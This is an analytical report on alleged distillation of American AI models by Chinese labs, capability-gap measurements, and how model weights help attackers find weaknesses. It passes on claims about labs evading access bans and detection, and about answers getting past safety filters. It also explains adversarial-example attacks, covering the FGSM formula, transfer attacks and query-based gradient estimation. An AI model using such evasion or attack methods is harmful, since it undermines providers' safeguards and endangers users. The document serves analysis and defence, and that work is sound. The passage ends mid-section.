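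Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. According to SecureWorld, the agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to V3 and R1 and listed Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 among its targets. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and the other two later that year, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later updates. Of the listed models, only some GPT-4 versions came out early enough to have been used in training the original V3 and R1.

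The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Including the purchase price of that data would hardly change the figure, since a billion tokens costs $15,000 at an assumed $15 per million. The agencies have a better case if they mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself, but they did not estimate that.

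The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. Later that month, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

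### The technique and the fraud

American developers distil other companies' models too. When asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered "Partly". Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, also by Lambert, cites this exchange and adds that Nvidia's Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models. These examples support the Ministry of Commerce's point about how common the practice is. But training on an openly released model is different from opening thousands of false accounts to get around a ban.

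Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants the United States to sanction laboratories for industrial-scale fraud but leave distillation itself alone. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, since any legitimate customer can turn answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three large companies while harming everyone else. Lambert would drop the phrase "distillation attack" and call the conduct jailbreaking or abuse. He worries that careless rules could drive Chinese open-weight models out of the United States and hurt the academics and small companies that depend on them.

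The administration has made a similar distinction, at least in words. In the week it accused Moonshot, Kratsios said legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

The line is harder to apply to individual customers, because a company testing a model with many thousands of questions can look much like one that is copying it. The September advisory recommends that American providers give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. A provider that guesses wrong would secretly give worse answers to an ordinary customer.

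### Did Claude Fable teach Kimi K3?

On 22 July, Kratsios made the most specific claim linking a teacher model to a student model. He wrote that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", using an internal platform that switched between means of access to avoid detection (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The September advisory repeated the accusation and listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly used for K2 and K3.

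Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have made a difference as a teacher for K3, though it could help later models.

The known dates would have left Moonshot only a short time to train K3 on Fable's answers. Fable was available until 12 June, when the Commerce Department restricted it and Anthropic switched it off worldwide. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so a team that had collected answers before the restriction would have had about five weeks to train on them. Lambert puts typical sets for this kind of training at around a million prompts. If each answer were 10,000 tokens long, a million answers would come to less than a thousandth of K2's pretraining text, so computing power would not have been the obstacle.

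But five weeks is little time for the reinforcement learning that has to follow, so Fable's answers could hardly explain most of K3's ability. They might have improved an almost finished K3 in a few areas.

Kratsios and Lambert could therefore both be right. Kratsios said that Moonshot used Fable while developing K3, but he didn't say that K3 would have been much worse without it. The timing argument also doesn't rule out that Moonshot learned from older versions of Claude. Anthropic had reported 3.4 million exchanges five months before K3 came out.

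Quartz (2026) reported that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. If he is right about this too, part of K3's strength may come from ordinary training on better chips.

### From collected answers to progress

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously.

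The official is right only if the developers trained their models on the collected answers, the answers improved the models substantially, and they did so more than the data the developers would otherwise have used. The MiniMax case is fairly good evidence for the first condition. The obvious way to test the second is to train the same model with and without the American answers, but no public evidence of that kind exists for any of the flagship models. Even a Just Security article arguing for sanctions concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improves a model.

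The number of answers collected is a poor substitute for that measurement. Lambert reports many cases in which answers from a particular teacher model unexpectedly made the student model worse, and says that working out how to use them is a research problem. Collected answers also cannot replace reinforcement learning. He accepts that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve post-training, and that copying can bring quick gains in an area where a developer has little of its own, but he would not call the campaigns a crucial factor in the Chinese developers' abilities. Fedasiuk reaches a similar view from the history. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and thinks that stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

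The third step depends on what alternatives a team has. Interconnected describes a Chinese team that tried domestic data suppliers and found their work too poor to use. For such a team, Claude's answers would replace something worse or much more expensive. Others could use open models from DeepSeek or Alibaba, especially in subjects such as mathematics, where Lambert points out that many models are now good enough to teach other models. Claude's advantage in early 2026 was in agents that carry out long tasks. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly asked it about such work, so they probably gained most where they had the fewest substitutes.

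Anthropic claims more than this evidence supports. It says that the accused laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, and that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthen the case for chip controls. The second claim is doubtful, because the model runs on the American provider's chips while a rival collects answers, and training on those answers is a small part of the total computation. Lambert describes access to foreign models as a way for developers short of chips to get more computing power, and says it is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. Chip controls would still limit the reinforcement learning that follows training on the answers.

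Relying on distillation may hurt a developer later. In April, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave Chinese developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The investor Kevin Xu, whom Lambert quotes, concludes that cutting off distillation might give the US a short-term lead but force Chinese developers to learn what they need to overtake it.

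### What happened when access tightened

By November, the American companies' defences seemed to be having some effect. Zhipu missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, that month, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). If the report is accurate, it is better evidence of dependence than any count of exchanges, because it shows what happened when distillation became harder.

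It is still one anonymous account of one model, and the delay attributed to the safeguards was short. Zhipu had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter of that size and, according to Zhipu, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion weights because of a new design.

The same sources expected more damage from a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences when Chinese companies use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

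## Have rivals caught up or overtaken by building on others' work?

Closed American models have led on broad measures of ability since 2023. Chinese models and open-weight models have trailed them by about six weeks to ten months, depending on the measure. A follower that stays six months behind is improving as fast as the leader but hasn't overtaken it.

The China–US gap and the open–closed gap are often confused. The first compares the best model from each country, open or closed. The second compares the best model that anyone can download with the best closed model, wherever they come from. The two overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But Alibaba kept its Qwen3-Max closed, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is an American open-weight model.

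### Turning scores into months

Most published figures look backwards:

gap = date the trailing model came out − date a frontier model first reached the same score

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. Moonshot had already been offering K3.1 Pro through its own service since 23 October, so for someone comparing countries, the model was only 52 days behind when it came out.

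Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), gives a range, from the nearest frontier model above the follower to the nearest one below. Another option is to draw a trend line through each group's scores and measure the distance between the lines. This reduces the effect of when models happen to be released but can hide a sudden jump.

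Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models are about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. It compares the length of the tasks that models can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones did, and the length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a gap of 5.5 × log₂(1.74) months.

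A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the frontier's current score, so it requires a forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 predicted when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April and given only to selected users. The trend for all Chinese developers implied a wait of 11 months, while Moonshot's trend implied 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 7.1 to 10.6.

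Moonshot seems to have taken about six and a half months to catch up with Mythos Preview. Its K3.1 Pro scored 162 on an index from the research group Epoch AI, according to a reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Scaling01 had put Mythos Preview at 161, but that figure was converted from Anthropic's version of the index and had a range of 158 to 166, so the two models may not be level. Even so, the forecast was probably too pessimistic about Moonshot.

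### China and the United States

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, and the error range of that score can matter as much as the gap. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, but its error range includes the scores of both Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nine months older, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro less than six months older.

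The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026. It used a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The method lets CAISI compare models that scored well on easy tests with models that scored less well on hard ones. It rates each model's ability in points, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

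DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4-Pro was about two months behind the best American models. It did nearly as well as they did on well-known public tests. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, it scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96%. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78%.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates a much smaller gap of two or three months, down from 12–14. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's or CAISI's figures but close to what some popular indexes imply.

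### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as V4-Pro. In Moonshot's own comparison on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three had come out in the seven weeks before K3.

Moonshot conceded in its announcement that K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who quoted the announcement in *Import AI 465*, also suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks in a way that somewhat reduced its general ability.

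The choice of benchmarks favoured K3's strengths. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work by AI agents, and none tested cybersecurity, long texts or serious mathematics. In early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI then tested what Moonshot had left out. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for cyber work, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which takes the figure from the testers' chart. The American models gained full control of the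 target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 never did.

K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to see their full ability, so the results compare what the models can do, not what the public can get from them.

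*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI security, attributes K3's remaining disadvantage more to unreliability over long operations than to missing knowledge.

### Open and closed models

For the open–closed gap, the estimates look like this:

| When | What the estimate covers | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* |
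| 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| January–May 2026 | General ability | 4 | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber attacks | 4–7 | AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| September 2026 | Assembling furniture from pictures | About 7 | Epoch AI |
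| October 2026 | Cyber attacks | 6–7 | Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* |
| 3 December 2026 | General ability | 3 | Raschka |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short exercises, but it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older on simulated network attacks. AISI is less confident in the second comparison because it had fewer simulated networks than short exercises to test on.

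Barry's October estimate, made with Jaeho Lee for Epoch AI, is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It doesn't contradict Epoch's four-month estimate for general ability, because an open model can be closer to the frontier in ordinary programming than in attacking computers.

The gap doesn't narrow steadily across Raschka's list of earlier releases. When their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Ergo was 175 days behind. American developers of open models therefore trail the Chinese ones by about three months, despite having easier access to chips. Being American or having access to chips evidently isn't enough if the companies with the best models don't publish them.

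Extending a trend has already produced a wrong projection. In *Prediction*, Dborin took a popular chart that showed open models gaining on closed ones and extended the lines until they met, on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka still measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin himself had doubted the chart because he found a steady gap of just under five months across 18 benchmarks.

### Why the same model can be two months behind or eight

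Part of the disagreement has nothing to do with when a test took place or whether the model was open. These estimates concern the same three Chinese models at about the time they first came out:

| Model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | CAISI's tests | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's main index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch's index, preliminary score | 4.4–5.3 |
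| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis's index for long-term comparisons | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Epoch's index | 6 |

Artificial Analysis chooses how much each test counts, and agent tasks and short programming tasks made up 58% of its main index. Scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but not to general ability. Epoch estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates models of similar ability, so a test that every model passes has little effect.

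Public benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability, because their questions can end up in training data and developers can train specifically for the skills they reward. This may explain why *How far behind are open models?* found a gap almost twice as large on private tests. It would also explain the pattern for DeepSeek-V4. However, outsiders can't check a private test, and CAISI belongs to a government in dispute with DeepSeek. In CAISI's favour, it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

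The private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. For a customer who just needs a program written, the popular indexes may be more useful, and on those Chinese developers appear almost level.

None of these measures includes cost, and a rival that is months behind in ability can still win customers on price. CAISI found V4-Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

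### What overtaking would take

Copying can bring a rival close to the leader, but to overtake it the rival must do something the leader hasn't done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that reproducing a leader's methods and training on its models' answers mainly help a company catch up. Of the routes the paper considers, only inventing better methods faster than the leader could put a company with less compute in front. Catching up still helps, because a company that is only a little behind needs a smaller invention to take the lead.

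Epoch's condition for any of this to narrow a gap is that it must help the follower much more than the leader. In a simple form:

gap = (leader's compute × leader's efficiency) / (follower's compute × follower's efficiency)

If a leader has a tenfold advantage over a follower, a method that doubles efficiency cuts the gap to fivefold if only the follower uses it and leaves it unchanged if both do. But if the method works better in large training runs, and so triples the leader's efficiency while doubling the follower's, the gap grows to fifteenfold.

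Published methods often give rivals no advantage over the leader, who can read the same papers, and people who change employers carry know-how in both directions. Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, but Epoch expects it to make up for only part of a tenfold shortage of compute.

How quickly rivals can catch up also matters. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But even a rival that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

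A company with less compute has reason to use it efficiently, and it loses less when a risky idea fails because its training runs are small. DeepSeek's record shows that good ideas don't require the largest budget. Epoch still doubts that such a company can invent faster, because testing whether an idea works at full size takes a lot of compute, and most of the biggest advances came from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

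Chinese developers have taken the lead on some tasks. K3 beat every other model, including Fable 5, in a popular contest for designing web pages. It matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, a skill that is useful for AI research. But these results each cover a single task, and they are weak evidence of who will have the best general model next year.

### What followers still spend on experiments

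Followers should be able to skip much of the research if copying works well. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tested this for Epoch AI with figures that MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed when they listed their shares in January 2026. They estimated how much of each company's research and development compute went into the final training runs of released models:

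| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Of the two Chinese companies, MiniMax spent more than three times as much compute on other work as on final training runs, and Zhipu spent seven times as much. A company that simply copied OpenAI's successful ideas would spend most of its compute on final runs, because it wouldn't have to try many ideas, as OpenAI does, to learn which ones work.

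Besides experiments, the other work includes unreleased models and the production of artificial training data, which a copier might need in large amounts. MiniMax's share is higher partly because of its Hailuo video models. Without their training runs it would be about 12%, but that is a minimum because Denain and Wu couldn't also exclude the research behind those models. They consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers three companies and has wide error ranges. It does rule out the simplest account, that Chinese developers wait for an American result and then pay only for the training run.

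The same figures can be roughly compared with older research on imitation. For each dollar spent on final training, OpenAI spent about $10.40 on R&D compute in total, MiniMax $4.40 and Zhipu $8.10. If MiniMax and Zhipu had been copying the kind of model OpenAI built, their costs would have been about 42% and 78% of OpenAI's.

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, 1981) compared the cost of developing and introducing 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries with the cost to a competitor of imitating them. On average, imitation cost 65% as much as innovation and took 70% as long. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that the product didn't reveal. Patents didn't do much to prevent imitation, since competitors imitated about 60% of the patented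 products within four years.

The figures for MiniMax and Zhipu fall on either side of that 65%. This may well be a coincidence, because both companies also invent their own methods and neither was copying a single OpenAI model. But it suggests that imitating a frontier model may be more like imitating an ordinary industrial product than copying a file.

### Is a model more like a file or a fighter jet?

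Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become harder to imitate as they have become more complex. Imperial Germany needed only a few years to build battleships that could compete with Britain's *Dreadnought* of 1906. China has had modern communications and cyber espionage to help it match the American F-22 fighter, but it has spent far longer trying and has struggled, especially with the engines. Much of what engineers know from experience is tacit, meaning they can't fully write it down in blueprints, and it is spread across teams and suppliers. An imitator also needs laboratories, factories and skilled workers almost as good as the original developer's to use what it has stolen.

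A rival can copy publicly released weights by downloading them, which it could not do with an F-22. Every copy works exactly as well as the original, and the user doesn't need to understand how the developer made it. The Gillis' argument therefore hardly applies to someone who only wants to use a given model. The cost of imitation, which Mansfield put at 65%, falls to little more than the cost of the hardware.

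Building the next model is harder. DeepSeek published remedies for its failed training runs without fully understanding them, and Zhipu had to adjust latent attention before it worked well. Yet these obstacles delayed Chinese developers by months at most. Moonshot released K2 seven months after DeepSeek-V3, whereas the Gillis describe delays of decades. AI research seems easier to absorb than jet engine technology, at least for a country with many good researchers, partly because an engineer can test a software change in days.

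Chips are the closest match to the Gillis' case. A state can steal a design and still be unable to manufacture it, and a chip that runs in one data centre can't also run in another. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China has about 15% of the world's AI compute. It also estimates that export restrictions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which spent roughly a quarter as much on chips as American companies did in 2025. The price and spending figures together imply that Chinese companies bought about a sixth as much compute as American companies that year. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the total American advantage at nine to one.

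Parrack thinks this matters more than a lead of a few months, because the more research AI systems do, the more research a country can get from extra chips. For similar reasons, Epoch doesn't expect the gap to narrow much within two or three years, but it is less sure about the longer run, when China may make better chips itself.

Nick Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that when developers share their methods, the leader finds it harder to stay ahead because rivals can copy its work. One benefit is that a single company or state is less likely to gain a monopoly over a very powerful technology. The danger is that a leader with a small margin can't slow down for safety work without being overtaken.

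Competition among Chinese developers fits his prediction well. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot all publish weights and borrow from one another. DeepSeek's V4 was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by May 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model for cyber work in June, Moonshot's K3 beat it in July, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led Epoch's ranking of open models on cyber in October. However, similar budgets could have produced the same close race without openness. The prediction is harder to test between China and the United States, because the American leaders publish neither their weights nor most of their methods. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of them, which suggests that secrecy doesn't guarantee a large lead.

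### Why a narrowing gap doesn't reveal its cause

Whether the gap between open and closed models has narrowed depends on the measure. AISI found that open models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber attacks in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On Epoch's index of general ability, the gap grew from about three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026. Any explanation that attributes a narrowing to American openness or to the alleged extraction campaigns has to account for why the gap narrowed on cyber attacks but not on general ability.

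Even if the gap has really narrowed, there could be several reasons. Scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since the autumn of 2025, and lists distillation as one possible reason, along with training aimed at popular tests, the advantage of knowing which direction works, and luck.

The measured gap can also shrink because the leader holds a model back. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 in June. Measures based on public releases count from June. Counting from February would add about three and a half months to the gap for any follower that reached the same level, even though the follower's progress would be the same.

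The Decoder tried to infer the cause from K3's pattern of strengths. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyber attacks, so a model trained largely on Claude's answers would learn programming and general knowledge but few attack skills. K3's scores fit that pattern, but they would also fit it if Moonshot had simply not trained K3 for such attacks.

GLM-5.3 weakens the inference further. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that the model could build complete attacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. If Anthropic's filters had kept this skill out of reach, Zhipu obtained it another way within two months of K3's release, possibly through its own training, answers that slipped past the filters or another teacher model.

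### What if the leader slowed down?

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue on LessWrong that the useful question is what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. They have a practical reason for asking. They want American companies to be able to delay more powerful models for safety work even without an agreement with China, and such a delay is much easier to defend if China wouldn't overtake during it.

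They divide Chinese AI ability into two parts. One comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as research tools. The list does not include American open weights or published designs. They single out distillation because they think it has plausibly had a large influence and is relatively easy to prevent.

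How much a US pause would help China catch up depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown. Suppose, for illustration, that China is six months behind and improving at the same speed as the United States, which then pauses for six months. If all of China's progress is homegrown, it draws level by the end of the pause. If half depends on American work and that half stops completely, China is still three months behind when the pause ends. Before the pause, the two cases look the same because the gap is a steady six months in both.

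A pause by American companies wouldn't by itself end the help that followers get from American technology. The leader's last public model would still be better than anything the follower had, so the follower could keep distilling it until its own model came close. The pause would limit what the follower could gain from distillation, but wouldn't stop it unless the companies also restricted access to their models. Smuggled chips would also keep working.

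*America First*, an essay on Substack, points out that some people in the American debate who warn that China would overtake during a pause also say that Chinese progress comes from American models. If Chinese progress does largely depend on American models, slowing them would slow Chinese ones too, and the danger of China overtaking is smaller than it looks.

The available measurements can't show how much of Chinese progress is homegrown, because the United States has never stopped releasing better models for long enough to test this. Experiment budgets and K3.1 Pro's rapid improvement suggest that the homegrown part is substantial. Zhipu's delay after American companies tightened their defences suggests that the part built on others' work is not negligible.

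## Does seeing inside a model help attackers find its weaknesses?

A rival can also study a released model to find out how to make it fail. The best-known method uses adversarial inputs: images, sounds or texts altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. Attackers can find such inputs without the weights too, so the benefit of having the weights depends on how much more often attacks succeed and how much less work they take.

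### How an adversarial image works

An image classifier turns the brightness values of a picture into a score for each possible label. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, but an attacker can keep the weights fixed and change the picture so that the loss goes up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a formula that does it in one step:

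change to the picture = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label and J is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ J has one entry for each brightness value, giving the rate at which the loss rises with that value. The formula keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value goes up or down by the same small amount, ε. The attacker already has x and y and can choose ε. The remaining term, θ, is the weights, and nobody can calculate the gradient exactly without them.

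The signs matter because a picture contains so many values. A simple classifier might multiply each value by a weight and add up the results. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight is 0.01 in size and the attacker shifts every value by 0.007 in the harmful direction, the total moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the attacker guesses the directions, most of the shifts cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.03.

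Shifting a photograph's pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, gave it. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger shift, a quarter of the range from black to white, which still leaves the digits readable to people. A basic classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a more complex network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

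The researchers also tested whether adversarial pictures calculated from one network's weights would fool another network. They trained a second network partly on adversarial pictures to harden it. Pictures calculated from the hardened network's weights fooled the first network 40.9% of the time, less than half the rate for pictures calculated from the first network's own weights. Using the target's own weights gave no such advantage against the hardened network. Pictures calculated from the first network's weights fooled it 19.6% of the time, compared with 17.9% for pictures calculated from its own.

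### What weights, architecture and queries are each worth

NIST (2025), the American standards agency, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. Under these definitions, an open-weight release usually allows only gray-box attacks, because it rarely includes the training data. But when NIST discusses adversarial inputs, it uses "white-box" more loosely, to cover any attacker who knows the architecture and weights. In that sense, anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access.

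An attacker without the weights can train a stand-in model, work out an attack on it and hope that the attack transfers to the real target. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research institute RAND, measured how much each piece of knowledge adds. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. It labelled 73% of the pictures correctly before they attacked it with Goodfellow's formula:

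| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither the architecture nor the training data | 18% |
| Training data | 16% |
| Architecture | 15% |
| Architecture and training data | 10% |
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |

Knowing only the architecture let the attacker lower the classifier's accuracy by a further 3 percentage points, and knowing everything lowered it by a further 10. Both gains are small next to the 55 points the attacker could take off with no inside knowledge. Knowing the architecture helped more, adding 6 points, when the attacker also had the training data. With both, the attacker made the classifier no better than guessing among ten categories, which gives 10% accuracy, without seeing its weights.

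Zhang and colleagues caution that the results vary from case to case, and the test used one small model. They advise the US Department of Defense to prioritize protecting weights and training data. Their figures support only part of that advice, since knowing the data alone helped an attacker slightly less than knowing the architecture alone. They also note that an enemy who knows an army has an image-recognition system can guess the general type of network with high certainty, because most developers use the same type.

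Having the weights also saves an attacker work, which these percentages don't measure. An attacker without the weights has to collect and label pictures and train the stand-in, and may still not know whether the attack works until the first real attempt. With the weights, the attacker can test it on an exact copy beforehand.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, had already explained why a stand-in can work so well. For small changes, the effect of a transfer attack compares with that of a white-box attack like this:

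effect of transfer attack / effect of white-box attack ≈ cos φ

φ is the angle between the stand-in's gradient and the target's. If the gradients point the same way, the attacker loses nothing by using the stand-in. At 60 degrees the attack has half the effect, and at 90 degrees it has none.

The experiments used classifiers for handwritten digits and for malicious Android apps. The stand-ins were trained without the target's training data and without querying the target. Attacks transferred better when the stand-in's gradients matched the target's more closely, but this didn't require an exact copy of the target's architecture. Simpler stand-ins usually worked better than more faithful copies because their gradients were more stable, and on the digits they worked about as well with a fifth of the data.

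Architecture seemed to matter more for poisoning, in which the attacker slips harmful examples into the training data. The best stand-ins for poisoning were generally about as complex as the target. All of these models were tiny by current standards, and most chose between only two answers, so the results are more useful for understanding how attacks transfer than for predicting success rates against a large modern model.

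An attacker who can query the real target doesn't need a stand-in. By changing an input slightly and watching how the model's confidence changes, the attacker can estimate the gradient. Testing a picture's 150,528 values one at a time would take at least that many queries, while someone with the weights can calculate the gradient in a single backward pass. But the latest methods have closed most of that gap. NIST reports that they typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and some need only the model's final label.

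If a model runs behind a public service, an attacker may need only several hundred queries to make up for not having the weights, though the provider might notice those queries. Having the weights helps an attacker much more when outsiders can't query the system, which is presumably true of most military systems.

Many real attackers use neither weights nor gradients. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages. Researchers reviewed 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, all made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. An attack that fooled the detector completely would not have been among those pages, so the study may have missed the most sophisticated ones. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including its face recognition,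 with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

### The Go program that lost to a bad player

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by completely enclosing it. In 2022, KataGo was the strongest Go program that anyone could download, and it played far better than any human. Its developer had published the finished network and earlier versions from throughout its training.

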